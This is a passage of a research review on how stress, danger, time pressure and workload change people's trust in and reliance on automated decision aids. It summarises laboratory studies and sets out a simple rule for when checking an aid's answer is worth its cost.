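Lyons and Stokes's participants relied less on a human adviser, and perhaps more on an automated map, when the routes were more dangerous. Their results may differ from Perkins and colleagues' because the two kinds of automation did different jobs. Perkins and colleagues' aid supported the decision itself, while the map displayed information that participants could judge for themselves. Hoesterey and Onnasch's results also fit this distinction, since height changed how people used the aid that recommended a decision but not how they used the aid that only narrowed the possibilities.

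A story about hazards can raise the stakes, but it may also make people wonder whether the aid has taken the hazards into account. A driver who doubts that a route planner knows about a landslide has a reason to distrust its route, even if the landslide would cause only a delay. Either the higher stakes or this kind of doubt could explain the lower reliance that Perkins and colleagues found.

*Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents* (Liehner, Brauner and colleagues, 2021) varied the stakes and the machine's reliability separately. At RWTH Aachen University, 43 participants each decided 108 times whether to have a package delivered by an automated vehicle or manually. They saw the vehicle's past record, which implied a 60%, 80% or 100% chance of success, and a picture of what an accident could damage.

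| What an accident could harm | Share of deliveries given to the vehicle |
|---|---|
| Only the vehicle | 64% |
| Other people's property | 73% |
| People and property | 42% |
| People | 36% |

Participants delegated more when property was at risk as well as the vehicle than when only the vehicle was. In interviews, they described damage to property as negligible. Describing a task as riskier apparently does not reduce reliance if people don't much mind the loss.

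The risk of injury made participants much less willing to use the automated vehicle, but mainly when it was fallible. When its record was perfect, they still gave it 83% of deliveries if people could be hurt and 80% if both people and property were at risk. The published averages imply that at the two lower levels of reliability, they gave it only about 13% of deliveries when people were in danger, compared with about 54% when nobody could be hurt. Participants seem to have responded mostly to the chance of an accident, as the argument from higher stakes predicts. If they had objected to letting a machine endanger people regardless of its reliability, they would probably have refused the perfect vehicle far more often.

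Refusing the vehicle also sacrificed little or no expected profit. The manual option never failed, and it paid within 10% of the vehicle's expected profit. For example, when the vehicle had an 80% chance of earning $4,000, its expected profit was $3,200, and the manual option paid either $2,880 or $3,520. Anyone who cared about injuries therefore had little reason to choose the vehicle. Outside the laboratory, the alternative to an automated vehicle is often a tired human driver, who can also injure people, so refusing the vehicle could make an accident more likely.

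The injuries in this experiment were fictional, and participants saw them only as a notice after each decision and a running count in the corner of the screen. Participants were unpaid volunteers who typically took about four seconds to decide. They could not check whether the vehicle would succeed on a given trip. The results are therefore evidence about whether people hand a task over, not whether they monitor an aid that is already doing it.

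### When caution becomes disuse

The only downside of extra checking is usually the time it takes, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely an error is and how much time is available. Checking leads to disuse when the person rejects help that was better than what they chose instead.

In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues describe a case where sensible searching may have led to worse choices. Twelve airline pilots acted as dispatchers on the ground and chose new airports for aircraft that could not land where planned. They worked under time pressure with a NASA aid that recommended a runway for each aircraft. In some scenarios, the aid also showed the estimated chance of landing there on the first attempt, which was at least 80% for low-risk aircraft and between 40% and 65% for high-risk ones.

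When the estimates were displayed, pilots looked into other options for 76–78% of the high-risk aircraft but only 37–38% of the low-risk ones. Without the estimates, they did so for nearly three-quarters of both. They also accepted the aid's recommendation less often when the risk was high (73–86% of the time, depending on the display, against 79–95% when it was low). High risk raised the rate at which they examined the weather reports and landing charts behind the recommendation only from 43% to 49%, and the increase was not statistically reliable.

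Sadler and colleagues designed the scenarios so that the aid always recommended the runway it calculated to be the best available. By that standard, every pilot who rejected the recommendation chose a worse runway. But the pilots didn't know this, and a 55% chance is a good reason to look for alternatives. They may also have cared about factors that the aid weighted differently, such as whether an airport had services for their airline.

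The experiment varied how risky the recommendation was, but not the consequences of failure. After a failed landing, high-risk and low-risk aircraft alike went around for another attempt. Pilots may therefore have been reacting to what looked like poor advice, which people would probably question even when little was at stake.

In other cases, relying less is clearly better. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could decline to answer, and some could consult a chatbot that was nearly always wrong. In two of the experiments, with 812 and 843 people, participants in half of the conditions gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

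With money at stake, people consulted the chatbot on fewer of the six questions, averaging 4.9 instead of 5.4 in one experiment and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the other. Their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17% and from 11% to 16%. Both experiments found the effect, and their samples were much larger than those in the other studies. But 10 cents is hardly a threat, and the change in behaviour was small. People still consulted the chatbot on at least three-quarters of the questions on average. They also did worse than people who faced the same stakes without the chatbot, who answered 33% and 27% of the questions correctly.

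Marcoccia and colleagues' chatbot was almost always wrong, so people would have done better by using it less, whatever their reason. The results therefore can't show whether money made people better judges of advice or just less inclined to ask for it. Hoesterey and Onnasch's study leaves the same question open because its aid was never wrong. Researchers need to test an aid that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

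### Trying harder without catching more errors

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) used such an aid and found that people with more at stake worked harder but caught fewer of its errors. The 52 participants looked at images of imaginary creatures made of blocks and decided which had a bone disease. They judged the same 40 images twice, first alone and then with an AI system that was right about 28 of them. The disease was mild and the bonus was £1.50 in the low-stakes group, while the disease was life-threatening and the bonus was £4.50 in the high-stakes group.

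Participants in the high-stakes group took longer over their diagnoses when they had the AI's help, but they were also more likely to give a wrong diagnosis when the AI was wrong. The two groups reported the same median trust in the AI. The argument from higher stakes correctly predicts the extra effort and is compatible with the unchanged trust, but it also predicts less reliance on unverified advice, and the high-stakes group relied on it more.

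Johnson also examined cases in which a participant had answered correctly alone and the AI then contradicted them. In the low-stakes group, an increase of one standard deviation in decision time went with roughly triple the odds of keeping the right answer. Johnson describes participants in the high-stakes group as deferring more to incorrect advice the longer they deliberated, but the published estimates for the two groups imply that extra time made no difference in the high-stakes group.

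The groups differed in their accuracy targets as well as their stakes. To keep the full bonus, the low-stakes group had to get 75% of the diagnoses right, while the high-stakes group needed 90%. The higher target may have convinced people that their own judgement wasn't good enough, which would give them a reason to rely on the AI regardless of the money involved. The study also had 52 participants and found a clear difference on one of several performance measures, so the result needs repeating before readers can put much confidence in it.

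If this result holds up, it may differ from the ramp result because of the kind of check available. On the ramp, worried participants could use two instrument readings to settle whether the aid's diagnosis was right. Looking again at an ambiguous creature settles very little, and may only make people less sure of their first answer. Johnson similarly suggests that people who cannot confirm their own judgement under pressure may defer to the AI. Nobody has tested this directly. An experimenter could keep the stakes and the aid the same and give only some participants a reading that shows whether the aid is right.

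## The case that stress has no single effect on trust

A third position is that stress or danger may not generally raise or lower trust in automation. Stress might change what people say about an automated aid without changing how they use it. It might also make some people rely on the aid more and others less, so that the average hardly changes. Both could be true, and in either case stress would still have an effect.

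Stress could well change trust ratings without changing behaviour. A trust rating is one overall impression, but reliance is a series of decisions about particular cases. Suppose a manager shouts at an accountant who is using a program that flags suspicious invoices. If a researcher then asks the accountant how much they trust the program, a bad mood may lower the rating by a point. But when the program flags an invoice that a supplier has sent twice, the accountant can see both copies and will block the payment as usual.

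### More trust in two AI partners, but no more reliance

McGuire and Bernkopf's experiment at the Naval Postgraduate School is the most direct test, because they wanted to study stress without time pressure. Of their 80 participants, 75 were on active military duty and 63 were men, and the average age was 32. COVID closures prevented them from recruiting as many people as they had planned.

Participants worked out the pattern in a sequence of numbers and chose whether the next would be 1, 2 or 3, then saw an AI partner's answer and chose again. Two partners, ALEX and SAML, alternated every ten trials. The researchers told participants that both were right about 90% of the time, which was true of ALEX, but SAML was right only 60% of the time. Everyone earned money for correct answers, but only half knew this and saw their earnings on the screen.

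After 40 practice trials, half the participants went through the Trier Social Stress Test and the other half did the placebo version. The stressor worked. Anxiety scores rose by nearly ten points in the stressed group but not in the placebo group, and the stressed group had clearly higher cortisol in the last two saliva samples. Participants then completed 100 trials with the AI partners, played the trust game and rated their trust in each AI from 1 to 7.

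McGuire and Bernkopf predicted that stress would increase reliance and leave trust unchanged. Instead, stressed participants rated both partners as more trustworthy (p = .009, meaning that if stress had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large in fewer than one experiment in a hundred). Stress had no overall effect on how often participants switched to a partner's answers. They switched to ALEX's answers more often than to SAML's, and stress did not reliably change that difference across the whole sample. This counts against the prediction that stressed people stop taking an aid's record into account.

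Among men who did not know about the payment, stressed men switched to ALEX's answers less often than unstressed men (p = .034), but stress made no difference among men who knew about it. Stressed men switched to ALEX more often than to SAML, by 27 percentage points if they knew about the payment and by 10 points if they did not.

McGuire and Bernkopf suggest that stress made the unmotivated men worse at noticing how well each partner was doing. If so, weaker thinking lowered reliance on a good aid, whereas the argument from weakened deliberation implies that it should raise reliance. But this doesn't fully explain the result, because participants had heard that both partners were about 90% reliable, so a man who stopped noticing results should have kept following both. These men instead treated the good partner almost like the poor one, perhaps because they no longer tracked the two partners'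 records separately.

The result may also be due to chance. The comparison involved only about 31 men, and McGuire and Bernkopf analyzed men separately only where their results differed from the whole sample's, which makes chance findings more likely. There were too few women to show whether they responded differently.

Decision times give little support to the idea that stress stops people deliberating. Overall, stressed participants decided about as fast as calm ones. Stressed participants who knew about the payment took longer to reject an AI's answer than to accept it, which McGuire and Bernkopf interpret as a sign of careful thought. But among calm participants, only those who did not know about the payment took longer to reject an answer, and it is hard to find one explanation for both patterns.

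### Less trust in an adviser during an imagined pandemic

Yang and colleagues found the opposite effect on ratings. Their 36 participants in Beijing were 23 years old on average and formed three groups of 12, one for each severity of the imagined emergency. A virtual agent called NAO advised them on the quarantine tasks. The researchers said it used advanced machine learning to give professional advice.

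The high-stress group's trust in NAO averaged 3.69 out of 7, compared with 4.66 in the low-stress group (p = .030). The study had few participants, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.6 points, judging by the published averages and spreads. Yang and colleagues had also expected stressed participants to accept NAO's advice less often when it contradicted their own choice, but acceptance did not differ significantly between the groups.

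The researchers had told participants to stay in the imagined state while they made their decisions, so some may have answered the questionnaire as they thought a frightened person would. This could lower the ratings even if their trust had not fallen.

Yang and colleagues also used light sensors on the forehead to measure changes in blood oxygen in the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in reasoning. When participants chose alone, activity rose reliably at nine of the 19 measuring points in the high-stress group and at three in the low-stress group. With NAO's help, the high-stress group's count fell to four and the low-stress group's rose to seven. Yang and colleagues suggest this may reflect the high-stress group's lower trust. It could equally mean that stressed participants were leaving more of the thinking to NAO, a form of reliance. Counting the points that pass a statistical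 threshold is also a poor way to compare the groups, since many points may fall just above or below it.

### Why the ratings may have moved in opposite directions

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Monterey | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Stressor | Speech and mental arithmetic before a panel | Imagined pandemic emergency |
| Task | Predicting the next number in a pattern | Planning and stocking up for quarantine |
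| Could participants learn how accurate the AI was? | Yes | No, because there were no right answers |
| Participants | 80, mostly male military officers | 36 young adults |
| Trust ratings under high stress | Higher | Lower |
| Switch rate under high stress | No overall difference | No significant difference |

Feedback could explain part of the contrast. In Monterey, participants' trust in each AI closely followed how reliable they thought it was (correlations of 0.79 and 0.76). Participants in Beijing had no results to judge NAO by, so a bad mood could affect their ratings more. The suspicion items on the Jian scale, which Yang and colleagues used, may have added to this effect. Feedback could explain why trust did not fall in Monterey, but not why it rose, since seeing results should have moved the ratings towards each AI's actual record instead of raising both.

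The stressors might explain the rise. Participants in Monterey had just faced an unfriendly panel, and an AI partner that did not judge them may have seemed like an ally. *Tend-and-befriend toward peers, fight-or-flight toward stressors*, by Oswald, Dvorak and colleagues, found something similar between people. After a group version of the Trier test, 121 participants in Freiburg chose whether to trust other people with money. On average, they trusted fellow participants in 2.5 of four rounds and members of the panel in 2.0. However, the experiment had no unstressed group, so participants might have preferred their peers to the panel anyway, and it did not test trust in machines.

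The Beijing stressor was a situation rather than a group of people, and NAO's advice was about living in it. Participants who worried about the emergency had some reason to wonder whether a program understood it.

The participants may also have differed in how they react to pressure. *Leading the Convoy* compared military and civilian samples in a convoy simulation and found that the two groups experienced the same situation differently and made different decisions. Pak et al. (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, found that trust in technology depended on a combination of who the users were, what the technology was for and how reliable it was. Such differences could easily make officers more or less trusting than students, but they would reverse the effect of stress only if they made the two groups respond to stress in opposite ways, which neither study tested.

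Small samples sometimes produce an effect that is exaggerated or in the wrong direction, so one of the two results may be a chance finding. If so, there is less disagreement to explain.

The two experiments differed in all these conditions at once, so comparing their results can't show which conditions mattered. An experimenter could test the role of feedback by giving all participants the same stressor and the same AI, but letting only half see whether its answers were right. The experimenter could also test the role of the stressor by replacing the panel with a frightening story for half of each group.

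### What a null result can show

Shirase's (2026) dissertation at the University of Missouri–St. Louis, *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, examined particular emotions instead of stress in general. Shirase tried to induce happiness, interest, anger, sadness or fear in people using a decision aid for X-ray screening, and measured their trust in the aid, their reliance on it, and how well both held up after it made errors. None of these was significantly related to the emotions, including fear and anger, which Lerner and colleagues' work suggests might push trust in opposite directions.

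A result like this is informative only about emotions that participants actually felt, and Shirase reports having induced "certain emotional states". Those emotions were also only as strong as a laboratory can produce, much weaker than what someone would feel in a burning building.

A result that is "not significant" is compatible with no effect, but it may be just as compatible with a large one. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, where participants stocked supplies for a group, the high-stress participants accepted NAO's advice in 55% of disagreements and the low-stress participants in 30%. This 25-point difference was not significant, though it would matter a great deal in a control room. The published figures imply that the true effect of stress on acceptance could plausibly have been anything from a 4-point drop to a 54-point rise.

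A study's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, depends on the size of the effect and the number of people. Suppose stress lowers people's switch rate by half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. An experiment with 12 people in each of two groups would find a significant difference only about one time in five. With 40 in each group, as in Monterey, it would find one about 60% of the time. If the effect were 0.3 standard deviations, the experiment would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The Monterey experiment found no effect on reliance, which therefore rules out a very large average change but not a modest one.

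A null result is more useful when researchers report how small an effect they could have detected. Oswald and colleagues, who ended up with fewer participants than planned, calculated the smallest effect their experiment had an 80% chance of detecting. Pooling studies also helps. Nitschke, Forbes and Lamm (2022), in *Does stress make us more—or less—prosocial?*, pooled 23 experiments with 2,197 participants on how stress affects trust, sharing and similar behaviour between people in games played for money. Stressed and unstressed groups differed by an average of only 0.06 standard deviations, which is fairly good evidence that the average effect is small, at least in such games. Research on automated aids has no null result nearly as strong.

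Feelings about the aid itself may matter more than feelings carried over from elsewhere. Drzakowski had 253 undergraduates search X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, with the option of using an automatic screener. Their feelings towards the screener and their trust in it predicted whether they used it and whether they monitored it for errors. In *Scared to Trust?*, a study of automated driving, people who were more anxious when they first met the system trusted it less after using it. Neither result shows what caused what. For example, someone who already doubts driverless cars will probably be both more anxious in one and less trusting afterwards.

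### When trust ratings predict behaviour

In both Monterey and Beijing, stress changed trust ratings but had no clear effect on behaviour. This is less surprising because the two are often only weakly linked even without stress. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the research and found that people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more, and that making automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. If stress also affects ratings more than behaviour, a study could easily be large enough to detect the change in ratings but too small to detect the change in behaviour.

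*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a stronger but still loose link between people's trust ratings and how often they followed an AI system's recommendation. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who trusted the system less made more use of the underlying evidence. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

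Convenience is one reason people rely on aids they don't trust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted AI systems' competence, especially in mathematics, but used them heavily. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option", one said. Even if stress lowered this student's opinion of the AI, they would still have no one else to ask.

Stress or risk could also change how strongly trust affects behaviour. The best evidence comes from the experiment mentioned earlier, in which poor performance would supposedly prolong the session. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016) describes it more fully. The 88 participants flew a flight simulator while a separate system warned them of problems. Each participant used one version of the system that was 90% reliable and another that was 60% reliable. For some participants the system's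 errors were mostly false alarms, and for others they were mostly misses, where the system failed to warn of a real problem.

Chancey and Handley distinguish compliance, which means responding when the system raises an alarm, from reliance in a narrow sense, which means carrying on as normal while it is silent. More false alarms reduced compliance, and more misses reduced reliance in this sense. The researchers then asked whether false alarms reduced compliance by lowering trust. For that to be true, false alarms have to lower trust, and people with lower trust have to respond to fewer alarms even when the false-alarm rate is the same. If only the first part holds, people may rate the system as less trustworthy on the questionnaire but respond to its alarms as before.

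In the high-risk group, trust accounted for part of the effect, through what participants believed about the system's purpose. In the low-risk group it did not, perhaps because people with nothing to lose don't act on their doubts. Danger might therefore leave average trust unchanged but make each person's trust affect their behavior more. An operator who distrusts an alarm might obey it on a quiet shift and ignore it in an emergency, while a colleague who trusts it would obey it both times.

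The Monterey data weakly suggest the same thing. The amount participants invested in ALEX in the trust game correlated with their reliance on it at 0.29 in the stressed group and 0.12 in the unstressed group. But with about 40 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

Chancey and Handley measured trust but did not manipulate it, so something else that varies with trust, such as confidence in one's own flying, could explain the link. In an earlier thesis, *The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics*, Chancey (2013) found that other variables might predict people's responses better than trust does, and warned against assuming that system characteristics affect responses mainly through trust. A longer session is also a mild threat, and nobody knows whether severe fear would strengthen the link further or break it by leaving people unable to act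 on their beliefs.

### Opposite responses behind an average

If stress made half the staff of a control room follow an aid ten percentage points more often and the other half ten points less often, the average would not change, even though everyone's behaviour had. Experiments like those in Monterey and Beijing would probably miss this, because each participant is either stressed or not, and nobody knows what a stressed participant would have done when calm. The only sign would be a wider spread of switch rates in the stressed group, where a standard deviation that is normally 15 points, for example, would rise only to about 18. An experiment that tests each person under both conditions, as Hoesterey and Onnasch's did, is more likely to find opposite responses.

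*The Effects of Social Context and Acute Stress on Decision-making Under Uncertainty* describes an experiment by von Dawans and colleagues in which socially stressed people trusted other people more, and raises the question of whether the cause was the bodily stress response or the experience of being judged. In *To trust, or not to trust?*, Potts, McCuddy and colleagues (2019) separated the two by giving some of their 96 participants a stressor with a strong element of social judgement, others a stressor without it, and the rest no stressor. Participants then played a version of the trust game at different times after the stressor, which let the researchers study the body's fast and slow responses separately.

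Potts and colleagues found that stress reduced trust on average, but it went with more trust in some people and less in others, depending on their pattern of bodily reactions. This is the clearest evidence for the idea that averages hide opposite responses, but the study divided 96 people among three treatments and several delays, which left few in each group. An analysis that combines several bodily measures can also find patterns that don't recur in new participants. The finding needs to be repeated with people and then tested with an automated aid.

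A much larger study, *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations*, found that hair cortisol in about 1,000 young adults did not predict whether they trusted another player. This does not contradict Potts and colleagues, because hair cortisol builds up over weeks or months and is not a measure of how strongly someone reacts to a sudden stressor. The result suggests that a single hormone reading is unlikely to identify trusting people.

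Sex is a less promising explanation than the Monterey results might suggest. McGuire and Bernkopf looked at men separately partly because they cite research in which stress made men take more risks and women fewer. But in the 23 experiments that Nitschke and colleagues pooled, the effect of stress did not vary with sex, the type of stressor or the delay after it. It did seem to depend on whether the money would go to a person or a charity, and on how complex the decision was. Differences between situations may therefore explain more of the variation than differences between people.

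Past stress may matter as well as present stress. In *Lifetime stressor exposure is associated with altered trust formation and social learning*, Nitschke, Mikus and colleagues (2026) asked 168 people about stressful events throughout their lives and had them repeatedly invest money with two partners, one generous and one selfish. People who had been through more stress expected less from both partners at the start (a weak correlation of −0.16). They then invested less with the selfish partner, but not reliably less with the generous one. If this carried over to machines, such people would be quicker to give up a bad aid without rejecting a good one. But the study measured each person at only one point in time, so it can't show that the stressful events caused the caution.

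Shirase found that propensity to trust, a stable tendency to trust automation or other people, strongly predicted how much participants initially trusted the X-ray aid. However, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which the same trait did not predict how much people relied on AI assistance. Screening operators with a personality questionnaire might therefore identify those who would rate an aid highly without identifying those who would follow its wrong advice in an emergency.

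Researchers would have to test the same participants both calm and stressed, more than once, to find out whose reliance rises under stress and whose falls. With only one session in each condition, they couldn't tell a lasting tendency from day-to-day variation.

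## Danger compared with time pressure and workload

Some of these results may conflict only because the researchers studied different stressors. Danger makes a mistake more harmful, while time pressure and workload make it harder to check the aid's answer, because time is short or other tasks need it. For example, a nurse who doubts the rate that an infusion pump suggests has less chance to recalculate it if four other patients are calling. If danger mostly leads people to check, while time pressure and workload mostly lead them to rely on the aid, both kinds of finding could be right.

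### When checking is worth its cost

A simple rule makes the idea more precise, though it is an illustration and not a fitted model. Let r be the aid's reliability, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, d the share of the aid's errors that checking catches, and c the cost of checking, in the same units as L. Someone who accepts every answer loses (1 − r)L per case on average. Someone who checks every answer pays c each time and still loses (1 − d)(1 − r)L to the errors that the checks miss. Checking is therefore the better choice when

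d(1 − r)L > c

If the aid is right 90% of the time (r = 0.9) and a check catches 80% of its errors (d = 0.8), each check avoids an average loss of 0.8 × 0.1 × L, or 8% of L.

| Situation | Loss from an error (L) | Cost of checking (c) | Average loss avoided | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 5 | 8 | Yes |
| More dangerous | 200 | 5 | 16 | Yes |
| Busier | 100 | 10 | 8 | No |
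| Crisis | 200 | 20 | 16 | No |

In the crisis, the loss from a mistake is twice as large as usual, but the loss from making a check is four times as large, so checking is no longer worthwhile. At these values of r and d, checking is worthwhile whenever the loss from a mistake is more than 12.5 times the loss from a check. An emergency that doubled both losses would leave their ratio, and therefore the decision whether to check, unchanged.

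Rushing can also make checks less effective. If a rushed check catches only 40% of the aid's errors, it prevents an average loss of 4 in the ordinary case, which is less than the 5 lost by making the check.

The rule assumes that checking never leads anyone to reject correct advice, which is often false. Suppose checking makes a person reject 5% of the aid's correct answers, losing 100 each time. That adds an average loss of 0.05 × 0.9 × 100 = 4.5, so the benefit of checking falls from 8 to 3.5. If the person rejects 10% of correct answers, the added loss is 9, and checking does more harm than good even if it takes no time or effort. Higher stakes then give people more reason to accept the aid's answer without checking. This might explain why Johnson's high-stakes group accepted more of the AI's errors, but not why they also took longer.

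The rule also doesn't predict what people do when they don't check. They may follow the aid or keep their own first answer, which can be just as quick. The rule is about behaviour, so it doesn't predict trust ratings either.

McGuire and Bernkopf argue that competing tasks and tight schedules can also weaken deliberation, so people might behave roughly as the rule predicts without considering whether a check is worth the time. Both explanations predict less checking under time pressure, but only a hurried person who is still deliberating will check when a mistake would be disastrous enough.

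### Paying to check an aid

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) had participants choose the best unmanned vehicle for each of a series of missions. An aid recommended a vehicle but was sometimes wrong. Participants could verify its advice with a calculator, but they lost money each time. The researchers used payments to make some decisions riskier than others.

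When the risk was high, participants verified the advice more often and were more likely to reject wrong advice. The rule predicts this when L rises and c stays the same. These results are also better evidence about the value of checking than those from the virtual ramp, because the ramp's aids never made a mistake.

Participants also reported a higher workload on the high-risk decisions, presumably because checking takes effort. Danger and workload are therefore hard to separate completely, and raising only the stakes in an experiment may still increase participants' workload.

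In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft used a similar task but gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. Participants caught fewer of the aid's errors when they had 12 seconds. So in similar tasks, higher stakes made people better at rejecting bad advice, while time pressure made them worse.

These two experiments are the best support for the distinction, but they were separate experiments. Participants with 12 seconds may have caught fewer errors because they decided that checking wasn't worth the time, or because they checked just as often but less carefully.

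### Less time, more reliance

Rice and Keller had people look for targets in a simulation with the help of a diagnostic aid. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) summarises the results for a highly reliable aid. People who had enough time tended to ignore the aid's recommendations and did worse than it would have done alone. They seem to have lost more by rejecting good advice than they gained by catching errors. People under time pressure tended to comply, and did as well as the aid or better.

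Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, also varied the aid's reliability, in a simulated drone search for targets. People under time pressure were again more likely to depend on the aid. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable, but performance suffered when its reliability was low. Having less time would probably have hurt performance whatever people did, so the poor results don't necessarily mean they were wrong to follow the unreliable aid.

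In their own experiment, Tunstall and Rice found that time pressure brought less benefit when targets were easy to find than when they were hard to find. People can check an easy target quickly and accurately, so they gain little by leaving the decision to the aid.

At least one experiment did not show that hurried people do better by relying more on automation. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave participants either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image of luggage. Some worked alone, some with a highly reliable aid and some with a less reliable one. When the aid gave its advice before participants inspected the image, time pressure made performance worse with or without an aid. When the advice came afterwards, time pressure hurt the performance of those working alone but neither hurt nor improved the performance of those with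 an aid. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

The timing of the advice may matter when people are short of time. Someone who sees the advice first has to inspect the image with the aid's answer already in mind, while someone who has already looked can treat it as a second opinion, which takes very little extra time. Showing the advice second could therefore help a hurried person without replacing their own inspection.

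Performance is only an indirect sign of checking. In another visual search experiment, researchers recorded how much people searched. People searched less under time pressure and also when they had an aid, which is closer to what the rule describes. But at every level of time pressure, person and aid together were worse at telling targets from non-targets than the aid alone. People can therefore check less than they would with more time and still override the aid too often.

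### Pathologists with ten seconds

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites Rieger and Manzey's experiments as a case of people relying less on an aid when time is short, but its own experiment found that medical experts relied more on one. The 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they repeated the estimates with an AI system's predictions beside the images. In each round they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

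Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance by how far each estimate moved towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). An expert who changed an estimate from 40% to 50% after seeing the AI's prediction of 60% would score 0.5. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = .017).

The increase is small, and the two-week gap makes it harder to interpret. An expert who ignored the AI would probably still give a slightly different answer the second time, and some of that change would count as reliance. If hurried estimates vary more from one occasion to the next, the score could rise without the experts giving the AI any more weight.

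Time pressure did not make the experts more likely to abandon a correct judgement for a wrong one. Here Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the proportion of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. The AI led experts to overturn a correct judgement in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7%) with the countdown, and in the same number without it. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 points otherwise. This difference was not tested statistically, and with only 19 cases in each condition, it could easily be due to chance.

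Relying on the AI may have been sensible. When the experts worked without it, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. When they had the AI, their average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 points with the countdown. The AI was a real system whose predictions were very accurate for only about half of the images, so its help was useful but worth checking. More experienced experts relied on it less. This fits the rule if experience makes checking quicker or more likely to catch an error, though experienced people may also just be more attached to their own judgement.

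A countdown is also an unusual kind of time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists are normally short of time because they have many cases to get through. They can still choose to spend longer checking the cases where an error would matter most, but a fixed ten seconds per image removes that choice.

### Busy operators

Workload makes checking harder in a different way, because the operator has to take attention from other tasks to check the aid. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants watched three automated displays that were right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time. Participants were worse at detecting the automation's failures when their workload was high. They also overlooked its misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. This makes sense because an operator can notice a miss only by looking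 at a display that shows no problem, whereas a false alarm draws attention to itself.

Eye tracking in this experiment showed that participants divided their attention fairly evenly among the three displays. Under the rule, they should have checked the least reliable display most, because a check is most useful there. They may not have noticed which display was least reliable, or they may have found it too much trouble to keep three separate records.

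US Army aviators showed a similar pattern when a system offered them help. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave 17 aviators four tasks to do at once, including tracking a target and handling communications. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators could hand any task to automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so if their performance on that task fell too low.

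The aviators accepted prompts more often when they rated their workload higher (the average rating was 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they did not, p < .001). Their trust in the automation, rated after each trial, did not predict whether they accepted prompts or how long they left the automation on. Scores tended to be better when the aviators used the automation more, so accepting help when busy was probably a good decision. Using the automation did not make the work feel easier, perhaps because the aviators kept watching it after switching it on.

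Compliance in this study was linked to how busy aviators said they felt, but the study doesn't show that workload caused it. Ranes and colleagues varied the order of easy and hard periods, and that order had no reliable effect on how much aviators used the automation. The prompts appeared only when an aviator was already doing badly, so struggling might have led aviators both to report a high workload and to accept help. Accepting a prompt is also a decision to hand over a task, which is different from accepting an answer without checking it.

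Whether the automation was 70% or 90% reliable also had no clear effect on the aviators' use of it. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both levels good enough. An operator handling four tasks may gain a lot by handing one to a system that makes mistakes three times in ten, because otherwise they would often neglect that task altogether.

### When a heavier load lowers trust

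In other experiments, people trusted an aid less when they were busier, which seems to contradict all this. In the best known, by Karpinsky and colleagues (2018), participants in a simple flight simulator used a joystick to keep a target centred while also watching engine gauges. A warning system helped with the gauges but was right only 70% of the time. When the joystick task demanded more corrections, participants looked less at the gauges and reported less trust in the warning system, although it was just as reliable.

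The contradiction mostly disappears once trust is separated from checking. Participants who looked less at the gauges were checking the warnings less, as the rule predicts for busy people, and their lower trust is a separate result. Karpinsky and colleagues reasoned that people who rarely look at a system judge less accurately how well it works. That could explain why trust changed but not why it fell, since people who misjudge a system could just as well overrate it.

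Sato (2020), in *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust*, tested whether participants had simply treated the joystick task as more important. Sato told one group to put that task first and the other to do as well as possible on all the tasks. A heavier load lowered trust in the warning system's performance when all tasks had equal priority. If trust had fallen because participants neglected the warning system for the joystick, it should have fallen at least as much in the group told to put the joystick first.

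The effect may also depend on the kind of load. In a later experiment in the same line of research, *Number of Interrupting Events Influences Response Time in Multitasking* (2024), how often events interrupted participants affected how quickly they responded but not how much they trusted the automation.

Fatigue, which makes any effort feel harder, produced a different pattern. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues gave 22 Army drone operators a system for identifying targets that was either 90% or 70% accurate. The most tired operators trusted the accurate system more than the others did, and the inaccurate one less. If tiredness stops people from noticing how good an aid is, the most tired operators' ratings of the two systems should have been closer together than the others'. But with two systems and three levels of fatigue, each group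 had fewer than four people on average, so the pattern may well be a coincidence.

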